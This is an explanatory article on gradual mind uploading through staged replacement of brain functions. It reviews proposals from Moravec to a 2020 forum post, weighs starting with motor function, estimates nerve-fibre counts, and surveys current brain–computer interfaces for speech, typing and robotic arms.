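# Gradual uploading by staged replacement of brain functions, and how a person would adjust at each stage

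## The proposal and what it assumes

Gradual uploading is a proposal to move a person's mental functions to artificial hardware in stages while the person remains alive. At each stage, a surgeon would replace one function or region of the brain with a device, and the person would adjust before the next stage began. A natural order would be movement first, then the senses, then memory and thought. If every stage worked, the person would end up with no biological brain and no memory of an interruption.

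In the more familiar version of uploading, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices, scan them and run a reconstruction on a computer. Much of the appeal of gradual uploading is that the patient is alive during the process and can report a problem if a stage goes badly, when there may still be time to undo it.

The procedure is hypothetical. No surgeon has permanently replaced a region of a human brain with a device. Surgeons do implant neural prostheses, devices that take over or support a function of the nervous system. The best known is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve of deaf people. Most neural prostheses send signals into the nervous system or read commands from it, and living tissue does all the processing in between.

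### Neurons, electrodes and signals

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. A human brain has tens of billions of them and more than 100 trillion connections, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from brain researchers at MIT. A neuron signals mainly by firing spikes, electrical pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels along a fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others. Plasticity means lasting changes in neural connections or responses, whether from experience or injury.

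The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick. Different patches deal with movement, touch, sight, hearing and language. Older structures lie beneath it, including the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, times and corrects movements.

An electrode is a small electrical contact that touches or enters tissue. Recording means using electrodes to pick up the voltages that neurons produce. A fine electrode close to a cell can detect its individual spikes, while a larger or more distant one detects the combined signal of many cells. Stimulation means passing a small current through an electrode so that nearby neurons fire. A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, and some also send signals back to the brain. Reading from the brain and writing to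 it both already exist "in partial form", according to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026).

Recordings of brain activity are still partial. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find that electrode probes typically record from hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time, all along the probe's track. In people, researchers record only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of the brain. No method has yet captured every spike from 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain, even a worm's or a fish's.

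### The proposals, from 1986 to 2020

Moravec (1986), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most vivid description in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. The patient is in an operating theatre, fully conscious, with a numbed skull and an idle computer alongside. A robot surgeon opens the skull and selects a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface. It scans the clump's structure and chemistry without damaging it, writes a program that models the clump's behaviour, and runs the program on a small part of the computer. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons. The surgeon and patient compare the program with the neurons, and when both are satisfied, the surgeon inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. The relays change nothing at first, but on command they disconnect the clump and connect the program in its place.

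The patient presses the button that gives the command, releases it and presses it again. "There should be no difference," Moravec writes, though a patient might not be able to detect one. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next, until no brain remains. (Moravec also sketches a slower route through the corpus callosum, the cable of fibres between the brain's two halves.) A brain has about 860 million such clumps, by the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons, and a surgeon who finished one every second would need 27 years.

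Ten years later the idea resurfaced on an internet mailing list. One member, Eugene Leitl, had called "soft incremental uploads" a myth. Forste (1996), in *soft incremental uploads*, replied that medicine might pay for them. He imagined neural-network chips that learn to mimic very small pieces of brain tissue. Doctors would use them to treat the loss of language and other deficits caused by small strokes, and healthy people would then want the same chips as enhancements. In time the chips would have more and faster computing power than the tissue, and the person's identity would have moved "into" the silicon. Forste compared the result to the "jewel" in Greg Egan's fiction, a device in the skull that learns to imitate its owner's brain and finally takes over from it.

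In a reply the next day, Carder-Russell (1996) thought that replacing a large portion of the brain at once would risk losing information and identity. He added that replacing small portions would be safer, provided that the person had time after each one to get used to it and accept it as part of the self.

*Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* (Koene, 2006) sets out the medical route more carefully. Koene, a neuroscientist then at Boston University, ranks three goals by difficulty: neural prostheses, whole brain emulation and mind uploading. Prostheses replace component functions. About 100,000 people already had cochlear implants when he wrote, and Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California was working on an artificial hippocampus. Koene argues that as prostheses take over one region after another, they add up to whole brain emulation. He uses "emulation"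 to mean function equal to that of the original, individual brain, a stricter aim than the usual simulation, which resembles some part of what biology does. Uploading then transfers the information of one specific mind onto such an emulation.

Each replacement must be specific to the patient. Koene compares the cochlear implants of his day to a wooden leg that comes only in a standard length. Years of practice change a musician's motor cortex, and a standard replacement would lose the resulting skill. Replacing the tissue that holds a patient's memories of grandchildren with a standard part would lose those memories too. Koene did not regard piecemeal replacement as the easiest route to emulation, since slicing and scanning a preserved brain probably needs fewer advances in instruments.

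In 2011, two teams reported closed-loop replacements in rats, which are devices that read from one part of the brain, compute, and write the result to another part. One device replaced a connection in the hippocampus and the other a small circuit of the cerebellum. In *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate*, Bamford (2012), who had worked on the cerebellar device, asked how far such replacement could go.

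His framework sorts the proposals along two axes, on-line versus off-line and bottom-up versus top-down. In an on-line approach, the artificial system develops alongside the living brain, and for a time the two run together as one individual. An off-line approach gathers data first and builds the replacement later, perhaps long after death. A bottom-up builder starts from small parts, such as neurons, synapses or brain regions, and expects the behaviour of the whole to follow. A top-down builder starts from the behaviour of the whole person and works down to a system that would produce it. Scanning a preserved brain is off-line and bottom-up, reconstructing someone from video and other records is off-line and top-down, and replacing a brain part by part is on-line and bottom-up.

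That left one case without a proposal, and Bamford filled it with a thought experiment. In it, engineers build a robot with a humanlike control system in a childlike state, then couple it to one particular human. Both feel reward for the same actions and work through the same body, perhaps with the robot's controller wired to the human's own senses and muscles. The two might then learn to identify as one individual. Bamford knew of nobody who seriously proposed this, and he left open how the two would share control and how the transfer would finish.

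*How to actually switch to an artificial body*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a method called gradual remapping and dismisses neuron-by-neuron replacement as science fiction. Surgeons would implant a few electrode arrays at places suited to general communication, such as the motor and visual cortex, parts of the frontal lobe, and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Each array would connect to an external device with its own function. The person would then follow strict rules, such as never doing mental arithmetic except through the arithmetic device. As the brain came to rely on a device, engineers would make the device more capable without expanding its connection to the brain. A device that at first received numbers would later receive an image of an urn and some coloured balls, and return the odds on the next draw.

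The devices would also communicate with one another, faster than any link to the brain allows, and further devices would report on how the others reached their answers. Over 30 to 40 years, more and more of what the person thinks of as "I" would, with luck, come to run on the hardware, leaving the brain as a backup. The post's writer rates his confidence as low to middling and calls part of the argument hand-waving. One advantage he sees over a one-off scan is that the person can stop at any point and "not be dead". Stopping might leave the person worse off than he allows, since someone who has done no mental arithmetic for twenty years will probably have become bad at it.

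### Matched and learned components

These proposals involve two sorts of device. A matched component reproduces the input and output behaviour of the brain part it replaces. A learned component works differently from the old part, so the rest of the brain must learn to use it.

Let *f* be the rule by which a piece of tissue turns incoming spikes into outgoing ones. A matched component needs a rule *g* that agrees closely enough with *f* on every pattern of input the brain will ever send. It must also change with experience as the tissue would have, or the person stops learning in that spot. A learned component follows some other rule *h*, and the surrounding brain changes what it sends and how it treats the output until the combination does something useful. The patient therefore does much of the work that engineers would do for a matched component.

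*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a version of gradual uploading in which tiny machines attach themselves to neurons, learn to simulate them and take their places. In the ideal case, each machine perfectly emulates the neuron it replaces, so the whole system behaves exactly as it would have otherwise, and the person need not notice any change.

Koene suggests a tolerance for how closely a replacement must match the original. Brain functions depend on the activity of groups of neurons, which already varies from one occasion to the next, so an error within the normal range should do no harm. But using that tolerance requires knowing the range, including in situations that never came up during testing. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the danger with a language model trained on a person's diary. It imitates the style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits,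 it will probably invent an answer, because the diary doesn't contain enough information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A device fitted to a few hours of recordings could fail in the same way.

The data needed for the replacements would also be hard to collect. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, describes a comparable current version in which a prosthesis with a validated model replaces each region in turn. Yet the data collection it describes begins by freezing the patient's brain and slicing it up. The problem is general, because mapping the wiring of tissue down to the synapse requires dead tissue, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. The largest human sample mapped this way so far measures about one cubic millimetre. In Moravec's scenario, the patient can stay awake only because the surgeon has a scanner that nobody has built.

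The proposals from Moravec, Chalmers and Carboncopies need matched components throughout. Koene's needs them by the time the prostheses add up to an emulation, and each must match a particular person. Gradual remapping needs learned components throughout, as does Bamford's coupled robot, where the learning runs in both directions. Forste's proposal starts with matched components and switches to learned ones halfway. His medical chips mimic tissue, but his enhancements do things that no tissue did before, so the brain has to adapt to them. A stroke patient, however, has already lost the tissue that a medical chip should copy. The chip would have to be trained on other people's brains, and the patient would have to make up the difference.

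Evidence about one sort of component is therefore of little use in judging the other. When a paralysed person learns to steer a robotic arm through an implant, we learn that a brain can use a device unlike anything it had before, but nothing about whether engineers can copy a clump of neurons. The hippocampal device in rats imitated the normal signals across one connection, in one task. This was a small success for matching, but it doesn't show whether a brain could come to depend on a memory device with a foreign design.

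The failures of existing prostheses also carry over poorly to matched components. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which ties consciousness to the self-maintaining boundary of a living organism, cites artificial limbs as evidence against brain replacement, though it calls the analogy a mild one. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and the sense of owning a prosthesis seems to depend on how far living tissue mediates the connection. But an amputee's brain has lost nearly all the signals that the arm used to send, and an artificial arm restores few of them. A matched component would, by definition, restore all the signals of the part it replaced. The limb evidence is a fair warning about learned components.

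### Assumptions that the proposals share

All of these schemes assume that the brain can be divided into parts that a device can take over one at a time. Moravec's scheme requires only that each part have a boundary in space, as any clump of tissue does. Gradual remapping makes a much stronger assumption, that functions such as arithmetic or recognising objects can be separated from the rest of thought. Memory fits this assumption badly. Koene describes memory as present in every place that experience has altered, so a device for one region would inherit fragments of many memories and perhaps no complete one. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student whom the McGovern Institute interviewed, points out that nobody has a list of all the circuits in the human brain. The two rat experiments used regions where separation is easiest. Bamford notes that the hippocampus and the cerebellum are relatively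 well understood and that signals run through them in clear directions, while the wiring of the cortex is far more complex.

They also assume that the connections between brain and device can carry enough information. Bamford doubted that the technology of his day could do this. Electrodes damage tissue as they go in, and inserting enough of them to sample most brain areas even sparsely would do substantial harm. Contacts on or outside the brain's surface do less damage but carry too little information to replace many functions at once. Piecemeal replacement temporarily increases the number of connections needed, because parts of the brain have far more connections with each other than the brain has with the body, and halfway through the procedure many of those would have to cross between tissue and machine. Gradual remapping avoids this problem by using only a few low-bandwidth links, but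 it has to assume that such links are enough to sustain a single mind across brain and device.

The third assumption is that the brain adapts. Gradual remapping depends entirely on this, because its writer leaves the hardest part of the job, the remapping itself, to the brain. His evidence is brain-controlled robotic arms and a camera that people "see" with through the tongue. Both are devices at the edge of the nervous system, so they are weak evidence that the brain could adapt to replacements for reasoning and memory. Matched components would require much less adaptation, but the patient would still have to recover from repeated surgery and put up with any errors in the copies. Adaptation also does not preserve what the person already knows. A new device may learn from the day surgeons connect it, but Bamford thought that getting existing memories into it was perhaps the largest problem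 of all.

Finally, the proposals assume that the person survives. Chalmers divides this into two questions: whether the resulting system would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. He leans towards optimism on the first and has no settled view on the second. Moravec's firm answer to the second is pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, not the "mere jelly" that carries it. Bamford holds that identity has no objective reality, and asks instead what could support a belief that the person had continued. He thinks a gradual procedure would better support that belief, because nobody could easily point to the moment when the biological person stopped and the artificial one began.

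## Choosing the order: why start with movement

No proposal argues in full for replacing movement first and thought last, though that order seems obvious. The closest is the timetable of the 2045 Initiative, which the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded to pursue immortality through artificial bodies. UPI (2013) reported three phases. In Avatar A, people would control robots with their minds, and by 2020 someone would "occupy" an android and feel some sensation through it. In Avatar B, five years later, surgeons would transplant the brain and part of the spinal cord into an android body that kept them alive. In Avatar C, between 2030 and 2045, the brain itself would become artificial. Nobody has performed the transplant. *How to actually switch to an artificial body* ranks it among the worst ideas in the field because a brain is harder to keep alive outside a human body than inside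 one.

Other proposals imply different orders. Koene moves from the senses to specialised regions such as the hippocampus, and then to everything else. Forste would begin with stroke damage, including damage to language. Moravec's surgeon works inward from the surface of the brain and so starts with cortex, regardless of what that part of the cortex does.

### The case for movement first

The case for starting with movement has to be assembled from remarks in these proposals. It begins with existing devices, most of which work at the edges of the nervous system, as Bamford notes. Engineers have decades of experience there and very little deeper inside it.

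Mistakes in movement are also easy to see. If a robotic hand misses a cup, the patient and the engineer both know it, and they can measure the miss and adjust the decoder, the algorithm that converts brain activity into an intended movement. A slight loss of judgement might escape everyone, especially the patient, who would have to use that impaired judgement to notice it. Bamford argues for small steps because each one gives a chance to assess and correct differences in functioning. This is easier to do when the function is visible, as movement is.

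Evidence from paralysis also supports starting with movement. The writer on gradual remapping points out that paraplegics lose control and awareness of much of the body and still seem to be "selves", as conscious as anyone else. He cites no clinical study for this, though few people would dispute it. He adds that someone who wants a new body doesn't need to keep the ability to control an exact replica of the old one, though a person with a trained physical skill, such as a violinist, might disagree. Finally, a user can switch off a robotic arm that fails and be no worse off than before, apart from the surgery.

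This reasoning holds for limbs, but it weakens as replacement moves into the brain. Switching off the arm is harmless because the brain that drove it is intact. If a surgeon had removed the motor cortex, switching off its replacement would leave the patient without a working motor cortex. People with spinal injuries still have a motor cortex, so their experience shows that a self can survive losing control of the body, but not what would happen after losing the motor cortex itself.

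The Conversation's *Silicon soul* objects even to starting with the body. It argues that cognition depends on how we interact with the world, so a robot body with poorer senses and movements would change the mind inside it. It compares this to handling things with a thimble on every finger. This is a good reason to demand a better body but a weaker reason to choose another order, because paralysed people remain recognisably themselves even though paralysis restricts interaction far more than thimbles do.

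### Four things called motor function

"Motor function" can mean the limbs, the pathway through the spinal cord, the motor cortex, or the cerebellum and basal ganglia, and replacing each is a different operation.

Limbs are the simplest parts to replace, although they send signals to the nervous system as well as receive them. *Linking cortex and contraction* (Haggie, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) explains that sensory organs in muscles and tendons send the nervous system information about force, length and speed. The spinal cord uses this information to adjust the next command. Someone using a motorised limb without similar sensors has to rely on sight to guide it.

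The main pathway to the limbs is the corticospinal tract, a bundle of nerve fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord. Some fibres end directly on motoneurons, the cells that make muscles contract, but many end on intermediate cells in the cord, which combine the command with signals from the muscles and also produce reflexes on their own. Present brain–computer interfaces for movement bypass all of this. They read from a working motor cortex and, however well they perform, replace only the spinal cord and arm downstream of it.

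The motor cortex is much harder to replace. By Haggie and colleagues' figures, only about one in 2,000 of its cells sends a fibre into the corticospinal tract, so a device that reproduced those outputs perfectly would still leave out what most of the cells do. The output cells' roles also change with the task. *The Cortical “Upper Motoneuron” in Health and Disease* (Lemon, 2021) describes cells in monkeys that fire during a precise pinch and help to drive a hand muscle. During a power grip, these cells fall quiet but the muscle still contracts, so other inputs must be driving it. A matched component would have to reproduce these switches between tasks.

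The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the brain that help select and learn actions. They and the cerebellum influence movement both through the motor cortex and through brainstem routes that bypass it, according to BrainFacts' *Brain Mechanisms of Skill Learning*.

Neither structure deals only with movement. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* divides the cerebellum into sensorimotor, cognitive and limbic parts, the last of which deals with emotion. As a sequence of movements becomes automatic, activity in the cerebellum shifts from the cognitive part to the sensorimotor one. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* provides narrower evidence about the basal ganglia. In that study, researchers damaged the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, in rats and then tried to teach them a timed pair of lever presses. No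 rat had mastered the task after 30,000 trials, and the few that continued past 60,000 also failed. The rats also failed to learn the task's structure, in which the pause within a pair differed from the pause between attempts, so the damage affected more than muscle control.

A surgeon who took "movement first" to cover all four would therefore be operating on circuits used for thought in the first stages. The rat cerebellar prosthesis avoided this problem by replacing a small circuit for one reflex.

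### Skills without a motor cortex

Whether an animal needs its motor cortex depends on what it is doing. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues trained rats in Bence Ölveczky's Harvard laboratory to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drop of water. The task needed exact timing but no dexterity. The researchers first rewarded a wide range of pauses, then gradually narrowed it (Harvard Gazette, *Creatures of habit*, 2015). After 10,000 to 15,000 trials, each rat had its own odd routine for filling the time. One scratched the wall, and another made a motion like a DJ spinning a record.

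The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex. On their first day back, the rats performed the same routines with no discernible change.

Other rats lost the motor cortex before training. They pressed the lever normally but never learned the timing, even after many months. There were 11 rats without a motor cortex and 15 intact ones (Ölveczky, 2015, lecture slides). The team thinks the motor cortex acts as a "tutor" to older circuits beneath it, which can run the skill alone once they have learned it.

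A later experiment from the same laboratory found a limit to this independence. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) gave rats three levers to press in a set order. Six rats had practised a single sequence until it was automatic, and five of them recovered their old performance within days of losing the motor cortex. (The sixth had used a contorted posture to reach the levers.) Seven others had learned to follow lights that gave a new order every few trials. After the same operation, their success fell to about chance, one in 12, and another month of training did not restore it. They could still press a lever but could no longer put the presses in the order the lights showed.

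When rats practised the automatic sequence alongside the flexible task, it too came to depend on the motor cortex. The researchers compare this with typing a password, which uses the same keys as many other words. People reuse most of their movements, so a person would probably keep fewer skills than the first group of rats did.

Humans also depend more on the motor cortex. Lemon notes that direct links from the cortex to motoneurons are best developed in humans, and according to *Acute Onset Quadriplegia and Stroke*, damage anywhere along the main corticospinal route produces a characteristic weakness. Ölveczky himself told the Harvard Gazette that people need the motor cortex for fine, dexterous movements. The motor cortex does seem to help humans learn movements too. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* reviews studies in which stimulating it helped people learn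 sequences of finger movements.

Some evidence points the other way even in rodents. Neuroscience News' *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* reports that Adam Hantman's group at the Janelia research campus briefly switched off the motor cortex of mice during a trained task. The mice stopped abruptly and resumed when the activity returned. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. Suddenly silencing the cortex may also disturb the circuits below it, whereas after a lesion those circuits have days to settle. Moravec's button disconnects tissue at once, so it is closer to the mouse experiment than to a lesion followed by days of recovery.

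The rat results complicate the claim that motor errors are easy to see. A clinic that tested only well-practised movements could pass a patient whose new motor cortex did nothing. The fault would appear when the patient tried to learn something or respond to an unfamiliar instruction, so a fair test would need to include those tasks as well as practised movements.

The experiments also suggest leaving the motor cortex in place for some time. Patients have to learn to use new limbs, and if the motor cortex is needed for learning new skills, replacing it early would take away something they need. A decoder that reads only the motor cortex may also miss skills that older circuits have taken over. Those circuits send signals back to the cortex, so the decoder may still pick up some of the skill, but nobody knows how much a lifelong pianist would lose.

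### How many fibres each cut would sever

Every replacement needs connections to the tissue that remains, and their number depends on where the surgeon cuts. The smallest of the major cuts is at the auditory nerve, which has about 30,000 neurons. Delipetar, Žarković Krolo and colleagues (2025) report in *A Neuroelectronic Interface with Microstructured Substrates for Spiral Ganglion Neurons* that most cochlear implants have at most 24 electrodes. That is at best one electrode for every 1,250 neurons. The effective resolution is lower still, because current spreads through the fluid and along the bone of the inner ear, and neighbouring electrodes excite overlapping groups of neurons. *Development of a non-human primate model for preclinical research* gives this as a main reason why users who follow speech well in a quiet room struggle with background noise and melody. Still, more than a million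 people have benefited from these implants, which shows that a brain can do a lot with a very coarse signal at the edge of the nervous system.

For the optic nerve, Pawar, Booth and colleagues (2024), in *Nerve fibre organisation in the human optic nerve and chiasm*, pooled 221 measurements from 21 publications. Individual counts vary widely, from about 400,000 fibres to more than 1.5 million.

Counts of fibres inside the brain are rougher. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (Rosen and Halgren, 2022) estimated the total in the corpus callosum by multiplying its cross-section by the density measured under a microscope, about 370,000 fibres per square millimetre. The total came to about two fibres for each path that a computer had traced through the callosum in brain scans of 1,065 people. The paper then used the same ratio to estimate the number of fibres linking each pair of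 360 areas of cortex. The estimate for any one pair is probably right only to within a factor of ten. A second set of traced paths gave about a third as many fibres overall. *Deficit of corpus callosum axons, reduced axon diameter and decreased area* puts the callosum of its comparison group at about 90 million insulated fibres.

| Where the cut falls | Approximate number of fibres | Source |
|---|---:|---|
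| Between two cortical areas in one hemisphere (median) | 6,200 | Rosen and Halgren |
| Auditory nerve | 30,000 | Delipetar and colleagues |
| One optic nerve | 1 million | Pawar and colleagues |
| Corticospinal tract | 1 million | Haggie and colleagues |
| Corpus callosum | 260 million | Rosen and Halgren |
| All links among 360 cortical areas | 2.43 billion | Rosen and Halgren |

Replacing a cortical area means connecting the replacement to every region the original was connected to, so the figure of 6,200 understates how hard the cortex is to divide. Each of the 2.43 billion fibres connects two areas, so an average area has about 13.5 million fibres to or from the rest of the cortex, not counting those to deeper structures. That is more than 13 times as many fibres as in the corticospinal tract. The electrode probes described earlier record from a few thousand neurons at most.

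This favours starting with the limbs and the spinal pathway, where the cut is comparatively small and even a coarse connection is useful. It doesn't favour starting with the motor cortex over any other part of the cortex.

### The peak in the number of links

Bamford says only that the number of links between tissue and machine peaks "at some point during this process". In a simple model, the peak comes in the middle.

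If a surgeon replaces a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the neurons, the chance that a link runs from an artificial neuron to a biological one is *f*(1 − *f*), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The share of links that cross the boundary between artificial and biological neurons is therefore 2*f*(1 − *f*), which peaks at one half when *f* = 0.5. Out of 100,000 links, 18,000 cross when a tenth of the neurons are artificial, 50,000 when half are, and 18,000 again when nine tenths are.

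Replacing whole regions lowers the count, because links inside a region never cross. If a share *w* of all links stay within their own region, and the surgeon replaces the regions in random order, the crossing share falls to about (1 − *w*) × 2*f*(1 − *f*). Rosen and Halgren estimate that fewer than 22 per cent of the cortex's pyramidal cells, which carry its long-distance signals, send a fibre outside their own area. If each cell counts as one link, 1 − *w* is at most 0.22. At 0.22, the halfway peak drops from 50,000 to 11,000, and the count with one tenth or nine tenths replaced drops to about 4,000.

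The order of the regions matters too. About half of the fibres between areas run to an adjacent area, so replacing neighbouring areas one after another would leave fewer fibres crossing between replaced and biological tissue than jumping around would. In the extreme case, a surgeon would replace one hemisphere completely before touching the other. At the halfway point, only the callosum's 260 million fibres would cross, out of some 11.5 billion pyramidal cells, which is about 2,300 links in 100,000 in the model.

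The model is crude, since a real neuron contacts thousands of others, most of them close by, and the estimates leave out deeper structures. But it shows a real conflict between large steps, which need fewer connections, and small steps, which are easier to check and undo. Bamford notes that replacing the entire central nervous system in one operation would perhaps need the fewest connections, but is barely conceivable.

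Even the efficient orders require many links between replaced and biological tissue. If whole areas were replaced in random order, about 1.2 billion fibres would cross between the two at the halfway point. Starting with the limbs postpones this problem but does not reduce it.

### Possible orders

The best version of the movement-first order would replace the limbs and the spinal pathway, then the senses. It would leave the motor cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia until surgeons were ready to replace central regions in general. The table compares this order with the alternatives.

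| Order | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs and spinal pathway, then senses, then central regions | Devices exist; errors are visible; users can switch a device off; the first cuts are small | Early success reveals little about replacing cortex |
| The whole motor system, then senses, then the rest | Finishes one function before starting another | Removes the part that teaches new movements; cuts into cognition early |
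| Senses, then specialised regions such as the hippocampus, then the rest (Koene) | Cochlear implants are a mature technology; medicine has reasons to pay for each step | Only the patient can report what a sensation is like; memory comes early |
| Damaged tissue first, wherever it lies (Forste) | The patient has already lost the function and has less to risk | Often starts with cognition; no healthy original to copy |
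| Small clumps from the surface inward (Moravec) | The patient can test and reverse each tiny step | Needs hundreds of millions of steps and a vast number of temporary links |
| One hemisphere, then the other | Fewest links at the halfway point | Half of the cortex becomes artificial before the other half has changed at all |
| Several functions at once through external devices (*How to actually switch to an artificial body*) | Leaves the brain in place and needs few links | Relies on the brain to move its own functions across |

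## Moving motor control to a device

A person who replaced an arm, or the spinal pathway to it, with hardware would need a new way to send commands to that hardware. Some paralysed people already use implants to control devices, and a patient would be in much the same position after the first stage of gradual uploading.

### From brain signals to movement

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most capable of these systems. Its user is a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids, each with 64 electrodes, in the speech area of his motor cortex.

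When he tries to speak, the equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters out slow waves and the noise that neighbouring electrodes share, then reduces the signal to two numbers, or features, per electrode. The first is how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which usually means a nearby neuron has fired. The second is the power of the signal in the frequency range of spikes. The decoder receives all 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Systems with electrodes on the surface of the brain instead use field features, which measure the strength of the combined signal of many neurons in a few frequency bands.

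Researchers next calibrate the decoder on examples that pair brain activity with the known intention behind it. A paralysed user makes no movement that researchers could measure, so they show a sentence or a target on a screen, ask the user to attempt it, and treat the prompt as the intention.

The simplest decoder is linear. For a computer cursor it is

*v* = *Wr*

Here *r* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each neuron or electrode feature, such as its firing rate above or below average. The result *v* gives the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. *W* is a table of weights with two rows and *n* columns, and each weight sets how strongly one neuron affects the cursor's velocity in one direction. Suppose a decoder reads two neurons, and their weights for horizontal velocity are 0.5 and −0.2. If the neurons fire 10 and 5 spikes a second above their averages, the cursor moves right at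 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 4 centimetres a second. Calibration uses regression to find the weights that bring *Wr* closest to the intended velocities in the examples.

Speech needs a more elaborate decoder. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each of 39 English speech sounds. Language models then search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sequence. The words appear on a screen, and the system can read them aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles the man's voice before his illness.

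The final link is feedback. The user sees the words or the cursor and adjusts the next attempt. Some research systems also stimulate the brain to produce a sense of touch, but most users depend on sight.

### What people can do with these devices

Over nearly two years, the man with ALS used his system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. With his earlier methods, a head-operated mouse and a carer who could interpret his speech, he communicated at between six and seven words a minute. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right.

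Free conversation was harder. He rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right at once, corrected another 13 per cent, and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. The system got the rest, about 14,000 sentences, wrong. He judged strictly, though, and often ran several sentences together, so one error could lower the rating of a long passage.

The same electrodes let him control a cursor by imagining hand movements, even though they sit in speech cortex. He achieved 2.9 bits a second, equivalent to picking the right square out of 196 roughly every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, he achieved only 0.8 bits a second on the same grid. The eye tracker was faster than the implant when the squares were larger, and he kept using his eyes for most of the system's own menus.

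Brain-computer interfaces can also let people with paralysis type. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an on-screen keyboard on which each letter corresponds to one finger and one of three movements: up, down or curled. The user attempts the movement and the decoder identifies the letter. One user reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), the other reached 47 characters a minute, and the faster user typed at 81 per cent of the speed of an able-bodied person on a smartphone.

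These figures are partly due to the language model. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026) studied the faster typist's practice sessions in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. The network that decoded his brain activity got about 10 per cent of characters wrong. If those errors were random, about four in ten five-letter words would contain at least one. The language model corrects most of them by using patterns in English. Robotic arms have no comparable way to correct errors, which is probably one reason they have improved less than speech.

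In the best recent result with a robotic arm, reported by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025), a man who had lost movement and speech to a stroke used the arm over seven months. He learned to pick up, turn and move blocks. He also opened a cabinet, took out a cup and held it up to a water dispenser. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a participant with a spinal cord injury controlled three groups of virtual fingers, with the thumb moving in two dimensions, and hit 76 targets a minute. The participant then used the fingers to fly a virtual quadcopter through rings, the ability the participant had most wanted to regain.

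| Function | Users | Performance | Length of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | 1 | 56 words a minute in daily life; 99.2% of words right in prompted tests | Nearly 2 years | Card and colleagues |
| Cursor | The same man | 2.9 bits a second | About 10 months | Card and colleagues |
| Typing | 2 | 110 and 47 characters a minute | Research sessions at home | Brown University; Nature Asia |
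| Robotic arm | 1 | Moves blocks; fetches a cup from a cabinet | 7 months | UCSF |

Each of these results comes from only one or two people, and a different patient might do much worse. Speeds in short tests were already high a few years ago. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier speech systems that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in natural conversation. Since then, the systems have improved mainly in accuracy and in daily use without a technician. Simpler devices have lasted longer. One person with late-stage ALS used an implant at home for around seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*.

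Developers are also moving the hardware inside the body. The man with ALS has wires that pass through his skin to a cart of computers, so he cannot use the system away from home. In September 2026, the Texas company Paradromics (2026) announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone.

### Whether the brain or the decoder adapts

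These devices can work because the user has learned to produce the activity the decoder expects, or because engineers have retrained the decoder to fit the activity the user already produces. The difference matters if gradual uploading relies on the brain to adapt to new parts.

Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, trained a linear decoder once, while each of two monkeys moved a cursor with its arm. The decoder predicted shoulder and elbow angles rather than velocity. They then held it fixed for up to 19 days, so any learning had to happen in the brain. They used only neurons that the electrodes could pick up every day, 15 in one monkey and 10 in the other. With the arm restrained, the monkeys had to move the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets using brain activity alone.

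At first the cursor wandered, but after about a week of practice, the monkey whose decoder used 15 neurons was accurate from the first minutes of each session. Each neuron fires most for a certain direction of movement, called its preferred direction. These directions shifted during learning and then settled, and 14 of the 15 neurons kept the same one over the last ten days or so. Nearly all of the neurons mattered, as accuracy fell by more than half when the researchers removed three at random from the decoder.

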